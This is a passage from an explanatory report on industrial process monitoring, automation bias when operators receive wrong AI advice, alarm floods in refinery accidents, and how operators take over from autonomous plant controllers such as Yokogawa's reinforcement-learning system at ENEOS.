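Balances can also miss changes. If the catalyst started to make the wrong product but released the same heat, both the heat balance and the overall mass balance would still look normal, and only a measurement of the product would show the change.

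### Slow drift

Plants change over the years, so engineers often update a monitor's definition of normal with recent data. A slow fault can then become part of that definition. Suppose a monitor compares each reading with the average of the last 30 days and raises an alarm when the two differ by three standard deviations. If the reading drifts upwards by 0.1 standard deviations a day, the average follows about 15 days behind, so the gap stays at about 1.5 standard deviations, well within the limit. After 100 days, the reading has moved by ten standard deviations and the monitor has probably given no clear warning.

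Engineers can keep a second monitor with a fixed reference, such as the first month after an overhaul. In this example, it would reach its limit after about 30 days. It would also react to legitimate changes, such as warmer cooling water in summer. Someone would have to investigate each alarm and decide whether to reset the reference, but a drift this slow leaves time for that. Hodge and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring over several time frames to catch both sudden and slow changes.

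### Combining monitors

Monitors that measure different things can each detect problems the others miss. Blakely found that a monitor that compares levels easily detects a sensor stuck far from its normal value. A monitor that looks for rapid changes can rate the same sensor as more stable than a healthy one, because its reading never changes. Mukherjee, Soderstrom and colleagues (2026) tracked how the overall pattern of readings changed over time in about two months of data on 56 variables from a real industrial process. In *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring*, they report that this detected both major and minor events. Methods that measure only the distance from normal can miss the minor ones.

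However, each extra monitor can add false alarms. If three monitors each raise a false alarm on 0.1 percent of checks and any of them can stop the advice, the combined rate can reach 0.3 percent, or about four false alarms a day with a check every minute. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut that number, but the system would then miss any event that only one can detect. In the EDF study, for example, most detectors found the obvious groups of anomalies, but few caught the isolated ones.

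A plant could use different rules for different checks. A large imbalance between the flows into and out of a tower has few harmless causes, so detecting one could be enough to stop the AI's recommendations. Statistical monitors react to anything unusual, so the recommendations might stop only if a second monitor also detects a problem.

### Trials that would settle the question

Almost all of these results come from recorded or simulated data, and EDF uses none of the methods evaluated in the study, according to the EDF paper. The missing evidence is a prospective trial, in which engineers would set the alarm limits in advance and then run the monitor on a working plant, including during start-ups and feedstock changes. Staff who cannot see the monitor's output would record when each event began.

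*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), a study of sensor networks, uses measures that would also suit a trial of an AI adviser. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. An alarm before the fault begins counts as false, and a fault that never causes an alarm counts as missed. The study compares methods by their delay and false-alarm rate at the same rate of missed faults, so a method cannot look fast by missing the difficult cases. A trial of an AI adviser should also record whether the advice was wrong at the time of each alarm.

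Engineers at one plant could measure a monitor's false alarm rate within months, but they would see too few exceptional events to measure how reliably it detects them. The monitor would have to catch 29 events in a row before engineers could be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of them. At two events a year, that would take more than 14 years at one plant, or about one year across 15 similar plants.

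If the monitors caught nearly all the events within a few minutes and gave about one false alarm a week, companies could reasonably rely on them for abstention and automatic fallback. If they gave several false alarms a day, or usually reacted after the operator had accepted the advice, companies would have to depend more on fixed limits and physical balances.

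## Whether operators notice wrong advice

If a monitor misses an unfamiliar condition, the operator could still catch the wrong advice. Psychologists test this in simulators, using an aid that gives correct advice for a while and then a wrong answer. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to go along with an aid instead of weighing all the available evidence. Because a simulator logs every click, these experiments can also count errors that participants never noticed, which the survey of Dutch pilots could not do.

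In three experiments with engineering students in Berlin, between 20 and 74 percent of participants in all but one group followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. In the remaining group, which had already seen the aid make the same kind of mistake, only about 5 percent did.

### The first wrong diagnosis

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked 56 students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until one of nine faults occurred, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. An alarm then came on, and the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. If the student ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click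 on an icon whenever it appeared, so they could never give the fault their full attention.

One group of 14 students worked without an aid. A second group received a diagnosis, a third received a diagnosis and a list of actions, and a fourth had an aid that carried out the actions once the student confirmed its diagnosis. All the students could check a diagnosis against the tank levels, flows and trends. The screen showed each reading only after a click and for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. Two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses, but the hardest ones also required two test adjustments to the system.

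The students had a four-and-a-half-hour training session and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and got the nineteenth wrong.

| Aid | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
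| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and automatic actions | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly, so most of the 18 aided students who got it wrong would probably have got it right alone.

The results for the three aids differ by only one or two students, so they are weak evidence about which kind of advice is most dangerous. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. The pilots did worse with wrong information from an aid than with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended an action than when it only identified the type of icing. If the same holds in plants, a wrong setpoint recommendation would do more harm than a wrong diagnosis.

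The life-support results also give a rough idea of how reliable such an aid has to be. When the aid was right, aided students were correct almost 100 percent of the time, against about 91 percent for the unaided group, a gain of 9 percentage points. When it was wrong, 57 percent of aided students were correct, against 93 percent, a loss of 36 points. If every mistake costs the same, the break-even formula for showing advice gives

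36 / (9 + 36) = 80 percent.

An adviser that was right only 40 percent of the time, as the model in the earlier example was during exceptional hours, would lower the students' accuracy from about 92 to 74 percent. The drop would probably be smaller over a long event, because the 36-point loss comes from a first failure and people check more carefully after one.

In the last 40 minutes, all the students worked without an aid again. The aided groups diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had at the start, and somewhat faster. Students whose aid had only advised them had also become better at keeping the oxygen level within its range by hand, while those whose aid had carried out the actions had become slightly worse at it. Two hours is a short time to lose a skill, and Manzey and colleagues suspect the effect is larger in real work.

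### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair. The other 7 did not check the diagnosis.

The timing of their clicks suggests why. While the aid was right, students who would later catch its mistake spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, those who caught it slowed down, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. The students who missed it were still following the checking routine they had learned but had stopped paying attention to what the numbers meant, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

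To test this, the researchers ran an experiment with 88 other students and stopped the simulation as soon as each one accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had skipped some of the necessary checks. Of the five who did all the checks, four could not correctly recall the readings. Three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fit the diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and this student could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

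Eleven people are too few to establish how common each kind of error is. But the result matters for plants that want to verify that operators check advice, because a log of opened screens can identify an operator who skips the checks but not one who opens every screen without taking in the information.

In the 56-student experiment, students also checked less completely when checking took more work. They opened 98 percent of the necessary readings when they needed two and 93 percent when they needed three or four. For the hardest diagnoses they completed 91 percent of the steps, and students with the most automated aid often skipped the test adjustments. Checking a recommendation that changes nine setpoints in a chemical plant would take far more than four readings.

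### Failures in training

Experiencing a wrong diagnosis helped much more than being warned about one. All 88 students in the later experiment knew that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many students accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after the aid had been right either 5 or 20 times in a row.

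| Earlier wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

These students knew how to find the faults. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that everyone first had to pass a 45-minute practical test without the aid.

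Students who saw the aid fail early trusted it much less afterwards, and their trust recovered slowly as it kept giving correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over the two-hour sessions, they opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for students who had not seen a failure, and they took no longer to decide. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept the wrong one. But the study compared half an hour of correct diagnoses with two hours, whereas an industrial advisory system may work well for a year before its first serious mistake.

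The protection seems to cover only the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar life-support simulator to study omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the automation gave no warning. They trained 23 students, who all knew the aid could fail. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers made sure those students knew about it.

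In the test that followed, the aid failed to report the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80 percent overlooked the tenth fault until the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. By the thirteenth fault the gap had almost closed, at 22 and 18 percent, because the first group had learned the same lesson from a single real failure, which in a plant could cause an accident.

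None of this helped with the wrong diagnosis. About 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, the aid had failed to report two of the previous five faults in both groups, including the most recent one. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge an aid's functions separately, so a missed alarm makes them watch the process more closely but doesn't make them doubt a diagnosis. In an earlier study by the same researchers, wrong diagnoses in training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them watch the process more closely when there was no alarm.

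A plant that trains its operators this way would therefore need a separate exercise for each thing its software does. These might include an upset without a warning, a wrong diagnosis, a harmful setpoint and a soft sensor stuck at its last value. Many companies already train operators on simulators, so adding the exercises should not be expensive. How often operators would have to repeat them is unknown, because the longest session in these experiments lasted two hours.

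### A light that is wrong half the time

Even people who know that an aid is useless may find it hard to ignore. In *Defective Still Deflective*, Brauner, Calero Valdez and colleagues gave 20 people tables of stock levels and expected demand and asked them to decide whether a company needed to order supplies, which it did if demand for any product exceeded the stock. Participants worked on one set of tables without help. In another set, a traffic light beside the table always showed the right answer, and in a third it was wrong half the time. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could soon tell that the faulty light was no better than chance.

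| Products in table | No light | Correct light | Faulty light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.7% | 98.4% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| 12 | 90.0% | 93.2% | 79.0% |
| All tables | 92.6% | 95.1% | 86.5% |

Participants could be expected to score about 92.6 percent if they ignored the faulty light and 50 percent if they always obeyed it. They scored 86.5 percent, which is what would result if they obeyed the light without checking in about one decision in seven and otherwise did as well as usual. For the longest tables, the same calculation gives more than one decision in four. Participants also decided a little faster with the faulty light than with no light, which fits this explanation.

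The participants were university students or graduates, the task was much simpler than running a plant, and a wrong decision had no consequences. Still, the effect of table length agrees with the life-support experiments, in which people also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. Brauner and colleagues warn that a support system can seem fine in tests with small, simple data and then fail badly in real use. An alarm flood, with hundreds of signals to check, is an extreme case of a long table.

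### An AI adviser for a formaldehyde plant

The aids in these experiments followed a script. By contrast, European researchers tested an adviser that worked out its recommendations from the state of the process, using a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the adviser works. A probabilistic model, built mainly from the equations of the process, detects a fault, predicts the next ten minutes and selects the action with the best expected outcome. The model recommends a range for each setpoint, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning picks an exact value. If that value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range.

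The participants were 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All of them had procedures on screen, and 25 also had the AI. They dealt with three problems:

- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and they had to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
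- A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor during a flood of alarms, and they had to control its temperature while a field operator made repairs.

Participants with the AI took their first action sooner in both nitrogen problems, after 107 seconds instead of 276 in one and 63 instead of 267 in the other. They also recovered the tank pressure faster. During the alarm flood, the two groups did not differ significantly on any performance measure.

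Mietkiewicz and colleagues write in their abstract that the AI reduced workload, but the overall workload score was about the same in both groups. Only frustration was clearly lower with the AI. The researchers also measured situation awareness, meaning how well people understand what is happening and what will happen next. Questionnaires after each problem showed no difference between the groups, but participants with the AI scored significantly lower on questions asked during the problems. The researchers suspect that these participants relied too much on the AI, while those who worked through the longer procedures came to understand the plant better.

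*Managing the unexpected* reports on 92 people who used the same simulator with four levels of support. Adding the AI to on-screen procedures again made people faster in the nitrogen problems but made little difference in the alarm flood. It did not significantly change the share of people who failed in any of the three problems. Filtering out unimportant alarms, a simpler form of support, did reduce failures in the alarm flood. That could be chance, since the researchers compared about a dozen measures for each problem.

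Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, use eye-tracking data to analyse the same experiment as Mietkiewicz and colleagues. Situation awareness improved with the AI according to the abstract, but was lower according to the results section. Participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. Some followed only the AI, some compared its suggestions with the procedures, and some used only the procedures.

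None of these studies set out to test wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's recommended values as "ideally optimal", and its designers had built the model for the problems in the test. Even so, its first answers were not always right. When the nitrogen supply failed, it first identified a control valve as the cause, then corrected this about ten seconds later. In the cooling problem, its first recommendation did not work, and its next was to call a supervisor. The researchers did not measure whether anyone noticed these early mistakes. They found that correct advice makes people faster and may leave them with a poorer understanding of the plant. A poorer understanding would presumably make wrong advice harder to notice, but that remains to be tested.

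### Tests of explanations

An explanation that puts the important readings next to the advice could help an operator who skips the checks. It might help less when an operator looks at the readings but misses that they conflict with the advice, since the right numbers are already on the screen. The three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow might have noticed the problem if the display had shown the actual flow beside the flow that the diagnosis implied.

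There is little evidence from working operators. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, tested two versions of an AI adviser with three experienced operators of a press line in the car industry. The AI had been trained on a month of data from a large hydraulic press. One version showed only warnings and error codes. The other added causes, indicators of the AI's confidence and recommended repairs. Each operator dealt with four simulated problems with each version.

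According to Apak, the operators spent less effort interpreting the fuller version and trusted it more consistently. The study recorded response times and decision accuracy but gives no figures for either, and it mentions no wrong advice. Even if it had found a clear difference, the cause would be uncertain, because the fuller version also told operators what to do. The experiment that Kotriwala and colleagues cite, in which transparency seemed to backfire, did include a large mistake.

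A proper test has to include right and wrong advice, because an explanation could simply make people more suspicious of everything. Suppose that without explanations, operators reject 2 percent of right advice and follow 40 percent of wrong advice. With explanations, they reject 10 percent of right advice and follow only 20 percent of wrong advice. If each rejection of right advice counts as an error, the total depends on how often the AI is right:

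| AI is right | Errors without explanations | Errors with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 3.9% | 10.5% |
| 40% of the time | 24.8% | 16.0% |

The same explanations would do harm in steady production but help in an exceptional event. A test that used the mix of right and wrong advice from only one of these situations could therefore give a misleading answer for the other.

### Rejecting good advice

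Operators can also make mistakes by distrusting an aid that is right. In Brauner and colleagues' study, people who had a correct traffic light could have scored 100 percent by obeying it. They scored 95.1 percent, so they went against it in about one decision in 20. When the company needed supplies and the light was red, they failed to order 8 percent of the time. Some of these errors may have been accidental.

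In the life-support experiment, students with an aid made almost no mistakes while its diagnoses were right, so they can have rejected very little good advice. But those students had not spent years running the system their own way. Apak's press operators were sceptical of advice that did not fit the normal running of the line, and could react badly even to a correct warning if it interrupted their work.

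In the formaldehyde plant, participants who departed further from the AI's recommended values tended to recover more slowly and less completely. Ignoring good advice may have hindered recovery, or participants who were already struggling may have had trouble carrying out the advice. A correlation among about two dozen participants is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Participants who followed the AI more closely also scored higher on situation awareness, although the group with the AI scored lower overall than the group without it. Following advice therefore does not necessarily mean understanding the plant less.

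### From students to control rooms

An operator who has run a plant for 15 years knows its usual behaviour far better than a student who has used a simulator for two days, and might recognise bad advice at once. But the operator may also have seen the adviser give thousands of good answers, which no experiment with students can reproduce. Manzey and colleagues make the same point about their own results, noting that participants had only hours in the laboratory to develop trust and habits that take months or years to form at work.

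The wrong diagnoses in the simulator were also unusually easy to detect. Students could find the relevant readings in a few clicks, and those readings were accurate and clearly contradicted the aid. At Texas City, the reading that an operator would have checked was wrong. The simulator's alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so a student learned of the mistake about a minute later, whereas in a plant that can take hours.

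These differences suggest that operators would catch fewer mistakes in a real exceptional event than the students did. However, the 36-point loss in the life-support experiment may overstate the harm that each piece of wrong advice would do in a real event, because almost every unaided student could identify the fault, while an operator facing a completely new fault might fail even without the wrong advice.

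Companies could reduce this uncertainty by giving their own operators wrong advice in a training simulator, preferably using mistakes their model has made. Each operator would provide only one clean result, because people check differently after their first failure. Suppose a new display cuts the share of operators who follow wrong advice from 43 to 20 percent. Researchers would need about 63 operators with the display and 63 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Few plants have that many operators, so several companies would have to run the same exercise and pool the results.

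## Whether operators can take over during an event

An operator who rejects wrong advice, or stops receiving advice, still has to bring the plant under control. Most plants rely on operators to handle the events that automation can't. Some vendors want software to do much more of that job, because people can be slow and out of practice when an emergency begins. Researchers who study how people work with machines reply that people can deal with situations nobody planned for, but they also worry that automation leaves operators badly prepared.

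### Why automation weakens its own backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why operators struggle to take over from automation. It describes designers who consider operators unreliable and automate every task they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

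After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner. If a temperature then moves the wrong way, the operator can't easily tell whether a plant fault or their last adjustment caused it.

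Operators also lose knowledge, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

An operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Something is already wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual and fewer other tasks. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

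An AI adviser gives the operator a more active role than full automation does, since the operator still carries out the actions. But Bainbridge warns that when people follow advice, they react more slowly than when they work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking.

### Later evidence

Strauch's 2017 article *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, argues that these problems remain unresolved. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* similarly finds that the ironies persist even though technology has become faster and more reliable. Both are reviews, so they don't measure how much worse operators of highly automated plants perform.

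Experiments support parts of the argument. In one by Wickens and Kessel, described by Strauch, people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation. In the formaldehyde simulator, participants with the AI scored lower on questions about the plant during the problems. The evidence on manual skill is weaker, because the life-support experiment found only a slight loss in one group after two hours and could not test for loss over years.

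Operators may also be tired when an emergency begins. The Berlin group that ran the life-support experiments tested 32 engineering students in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and the rest had one that also carried out the actions once they confirmed its diagnosis. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the students worked without the aid in the first and last. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, near the end of the second session, which was the night session for half the students.

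| | Day | Night without sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students checked more carefully, perhaps because they knew they were more likely to make mistakes. The extra checking took effort, and they became slower at a second task as the night went on. Tiredness might have a different effect in a busy control room, where operators have less attention to spare for checking.

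With the more automated aid, students identified faults as quickly at night as during the day. When they had to work without it again, they were considerably slower at night. Students whose aid only diagnosed faults did not show this extra slowing. These results fit Bainbridge's argument, although the statistical evidence for a difference between the two aids was borderline. They suggest that the automation that most helps tired operators perform may also leave them least prepared for its failure.

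### A 15-minute emergency

An operator with the right skills can still run out of time. As an illustration, suppose a plant has a process safety time of 15 minutes, so a fault will cause a hazardous event after 15 minutes if nobody intervenes. These invented figures show how long the crew needs to respond:

| Step | Minutes | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: an alarm reports the fault | 4 | An earlier warning, such as a physical balance |
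| Attention: the operator turns to the alarm | 3 | Fewer competing alarms, or a second operator |
| Diagnosis: the operator finds the cause | 6 | Correct advice, or a response that suits any cause |
| Field action: a colleague walks to a valve and closes it | 5 | A valve that the control room can close |
| Total | 18 | |

The crew would be three minutes late. The total would fall to 14 minutes with either a remotely operated valve that cut the last step to one minute or correct AI advice that cut diagnosis to two. If the advice was wrong, the field operator would close the wrong valve at minute 14, with one minute left to find and correct the mistake.

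An average of 14 minutes isn't good enough, because some responses take longer. If response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three minutes, the crew will be late in 37 percent of events. Combining the remote valve with correct advice reduces the average to 10 minutes, and the crew is then late about one time in 20. If the operator can shut the plant down from the control room without finding the cause, the average is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 minutes, and the crew is late about one time in 100. The crew also has only 13 minutes if the pressure keeps rising for two minutes after the valve closes.

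### Alarm floods

In a real upset, operators can take much longer than three minutes to turn to the right alarm. On 20 September 2022, naphtha, a flammable liquid, escaped from the fuel gas system of a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and caught fire, killing two employees. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms at one operating position in the 12 hours around the accident, or about five a minute. Industry guidance defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and in the last two hours the operators received between 24 and 281 every 10 minutes.

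At 6:10 p.m., a high-priority alarm warned that liquid was building up in a drum meant for fuel gas. An operator radioed the staff outside at 6:17, and by then the position had received 55 alarms. The operators had already switched much of the plant to manual control. One recalled that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in." An attention step of seven minutes, the time between the alarm and the radio call, would raise the total in the illustration from 18 to 22 minutes.

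Closing one valve could have stopped the flow of naphtha into the drum. The CSB concludes that the flood of alarms delayed the operators and distracted them from the source of the liquid. It also judges that shutting down or circulating the liquid within the unit would probably have given them a chance to cope.

Monthly averages can hide this danger. An international guideline recommends that a plant spend less than about 1 percent of its time in alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. That allows up to about 7.2 hours in 30 days, all of which could fall within one operator's shift. The Toledo position averaged 9.5 alarms an hour the day before the accident and 254.5 on the day itself. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery now also measures alarm floods daily and reviews each time a position receives more than a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

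Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found a similar pattern in the 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists too many alarms and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Neither accident involved AI advice, but an AI system that added its own messages to so many alarms could easily make the overload worse.

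### The case for automatic recovery

If detection, attention and diagnosis use up most of the available time, a design that responds without a person may be safer. Automatic equipment can act within seconds of detecting a problem, and it carries out the same tested sequence at any hour. It also stops production without the hesitation an operator might feel. In the illustration, an automatic shutdown that took one minute would finish five minutes after the fault.

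Supporters can also use Bainbridge's argument to make a case against relying on people. If automation takes away the practice operators need to take over, a company that automates more of its plant while counting on them to take over in emergencies makes them less able to do so. Bainbridge accepts part of this. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response at any cost. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she writes, nobody should build the plant.

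This is a strong argument for automatic shutdown, and for runtime assurance where a simpler controller can keep the plant safe. It is a weaker argument for an AI that tries to keep production going through a new fault, because that usually requires a correct diagnosis. Honeywell's system for Borouge is meant to resolve abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Honeywell reports that in pilots the system predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average. But a sudden fault gives no sign beforehand, so in the illustration even a perfect warning could save at most the four minutes of detection time.

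Honeywell also expects such systems to let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. By Bainbridge's reasoning, those operators would struggle if the system failed. Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes* describes a related project with Chevron that looks for patterns in past alarms and the operator actions that restored normal operation. Because that project relies on past events, it would have little to work from in an unprecedented one.

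### Autonomous plants so far

The longest record comes from the distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials uses Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning controller. Operators used to adjust two valves there about every 15 minutes, because conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while making the best use of waste heat. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article produced with Yokogawa's support, the controller trained on a simulator, gave advice for six months while operators entered the settings they accepted, and then controlled the valves itself.

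In early 2022 the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. It has since operated for more than four years, through temperature changes of about 40 °C, daily changes in feedstock and regular maintenance shutdowns. Steam use fell by about 40 percent compared with manual control. The AI works within fixed limits, the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch the AI off.

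Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that operators phoned a manager several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI. The AI was working well, but it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, which is automation surprise. They later became comfortable with it, and the staff now put its reliability at 100 percent.

That confidence makes the fallback more important. Staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, but before 2022 normal operation meant adjusting the two valves by hand. Operators have hardly done this for four years, and new employees may never have done it. They would have to do it while dealing with the problem that made them stop the AI.

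The evidence on plant changes is also unclear. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but the company's later account says that a new version, refined with data from the plant, began operating after that shutdown. The model may well have been robust, but the accounts don't show how the old version would have performed over the following year.

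In a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the plant uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and needs far fewer manual interventions. It defines this kind of AI as able to handle new situations only "to a certain extent". The plant keeps its existing safety functions. *Honeywell powers industry first AI autonomous energy facility* (2026) reports that a trial in a working plant at Borouge showed potential gains in efficiency and reliability.

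These accounts show that AI can run difficult processes through ordinary variation. None describes an equipment failure that the AI handled or an operator who took over in an emergency. Even four years without trouble is limited evidence about rare events. If a serious failure occurred once every two years on average, a plant would have a 14 percent chance of going four years without one.

### What people can add

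People can use information that no sensor records, such as the smell of a leak. At Milford Haven, a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Nothing would have prompted software that relied on that signal to search for another way to move the liquid. A person at the valve might have found the fault and used a hand valve or a temporary route. The operators there did not find it in time, so being able to improvise does not guarantee that people will do so successfully.

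Bainbridge argues that people can be impressive problem solvers but are much less effective under time pressure. Written procedures can't cover every event, so somebody has to fill in the gaps. People may therefore be most useful after automatic equipment has made the plant safe, when they have time to find out what happened and decide how to recover.

A Yokogawa representative also says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that staff must still monitor the plant from the control room. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*, which covers the same column when JSR owned it, quotes Yokogawa and JSR as saying that veteran operators must still intervene "in many situations".

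### When the operator and the AI disagree

An active AI and an operator running the same plant may try to do different things. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, treats the AI as a second decision-maker and measures how it and the operator differ in observation, interpretation and action. A difference in observation usually leads to one in interpretation and then in action, but a conflict can start at any of these stages.

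- The observation difference is the AI's reading minus the operator's. If the AI's sensor shows 94 °C and the operator reads 100 °C on a local gauge, the difference is −6 °C. For several measurements, Wen squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root.
- The interpretation difference compares the AI's conclusion with the operator's, such as a cooling fault or a feed fault. To measure its size, Wen compares the probabilities they give each answer, using a formula called cross-entropy.
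- The action difference is the AI's control action minus the operator's. If the AI would open the cooling valve to 40 percent and the operator to 70, the difference is −30 percentage points.

Wen then multiplies the probability of conflict by its severity to get a risk. Severity is eᵈ − 1, where d is the size of the difference. A difference of 6 °C gives a severity of about 402, but the same difference in Fahrenheit, 10.8 °F, gives about 49,000. Engineers would therefore have to put all the differences on a common scale first. Cross-entropy also needs care, because it is 0.69 rather than zero when the AI and the operator agree completely that each of two faults has a 50 percent chance.

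Wen acknowledges that human observation and interpretation are hard to quantify, and the paper reports no experiment. Agreement between an AI and an operator can also be misleading, because equal errors cancel in Wen's equations. If both had relied on the faulty level transmitter at Texas City, their observation difference would have been zero.

Separating the stages could still help a crew find the source of a dispute. In the temperature example, checking a third instrument would be more useful than arguing about the valve. Wen suggests that a person outside the dispute could decide urgent cases, and that for now AI should not take priority over people. But a supervisor who took four minutes to decide would use more than a quarter of a 15-minute process safety time. The plant would need a safe default while the supervisor decided, such as cutting the feed.

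### Practising a takeover

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period every shift. This may reduce the steam saving only modestly. If the Yokkaichi operators ran the column by hand for one hour in eight and used as much steam as they did before, the saving would fall from 40 to 35 percent. Each operator would make about four rounds of valve adjustments per shift. The practice should happen during steady production, when mistakes are easy to correct.

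Routine manual control teaches operators little about faults, so they also need simulator drills. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Trainers can't simulate unknown faults, but they can use rare faults that the trainees don't know about to teach general problem-solving. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

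A useful drill would start in the middle of an upset, with the AI's last setpoints still active and alarms arriving as fast as they did at Toledo. Some drills should take place late in a night shift. Instructors could time detection, attention, diagnosis and action separately, then use those measurements to replace the guesses in a time budget. Drills should also include cases where the right decision is to shut down. After Toledo, CSB recommended that the refinery give employees clear authority to stop unsafe work and train them regularly to use it.

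A staged handover can give operators the time they lack. Automatic equipment first moves the plant to a condition it can sustain, for example by reducing the feed, and operators then take over one control loop at a time. If the feed cut extended the available time from 15 to 45 minutes, they could spend 15 to 30 minutes getting a feel for the process, as manual operators once did. The screen should show which loops are still automatic, because Bainbridge stresses that people need to know which tasks the computer is doing. Loops that work well can stay automatic so operators can think about the fault.

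ENEOS could also train new operators by returning its AI to its earlier advisory role for a week or two each year, so that operators would again decide on the valve settings and enter them by hand.
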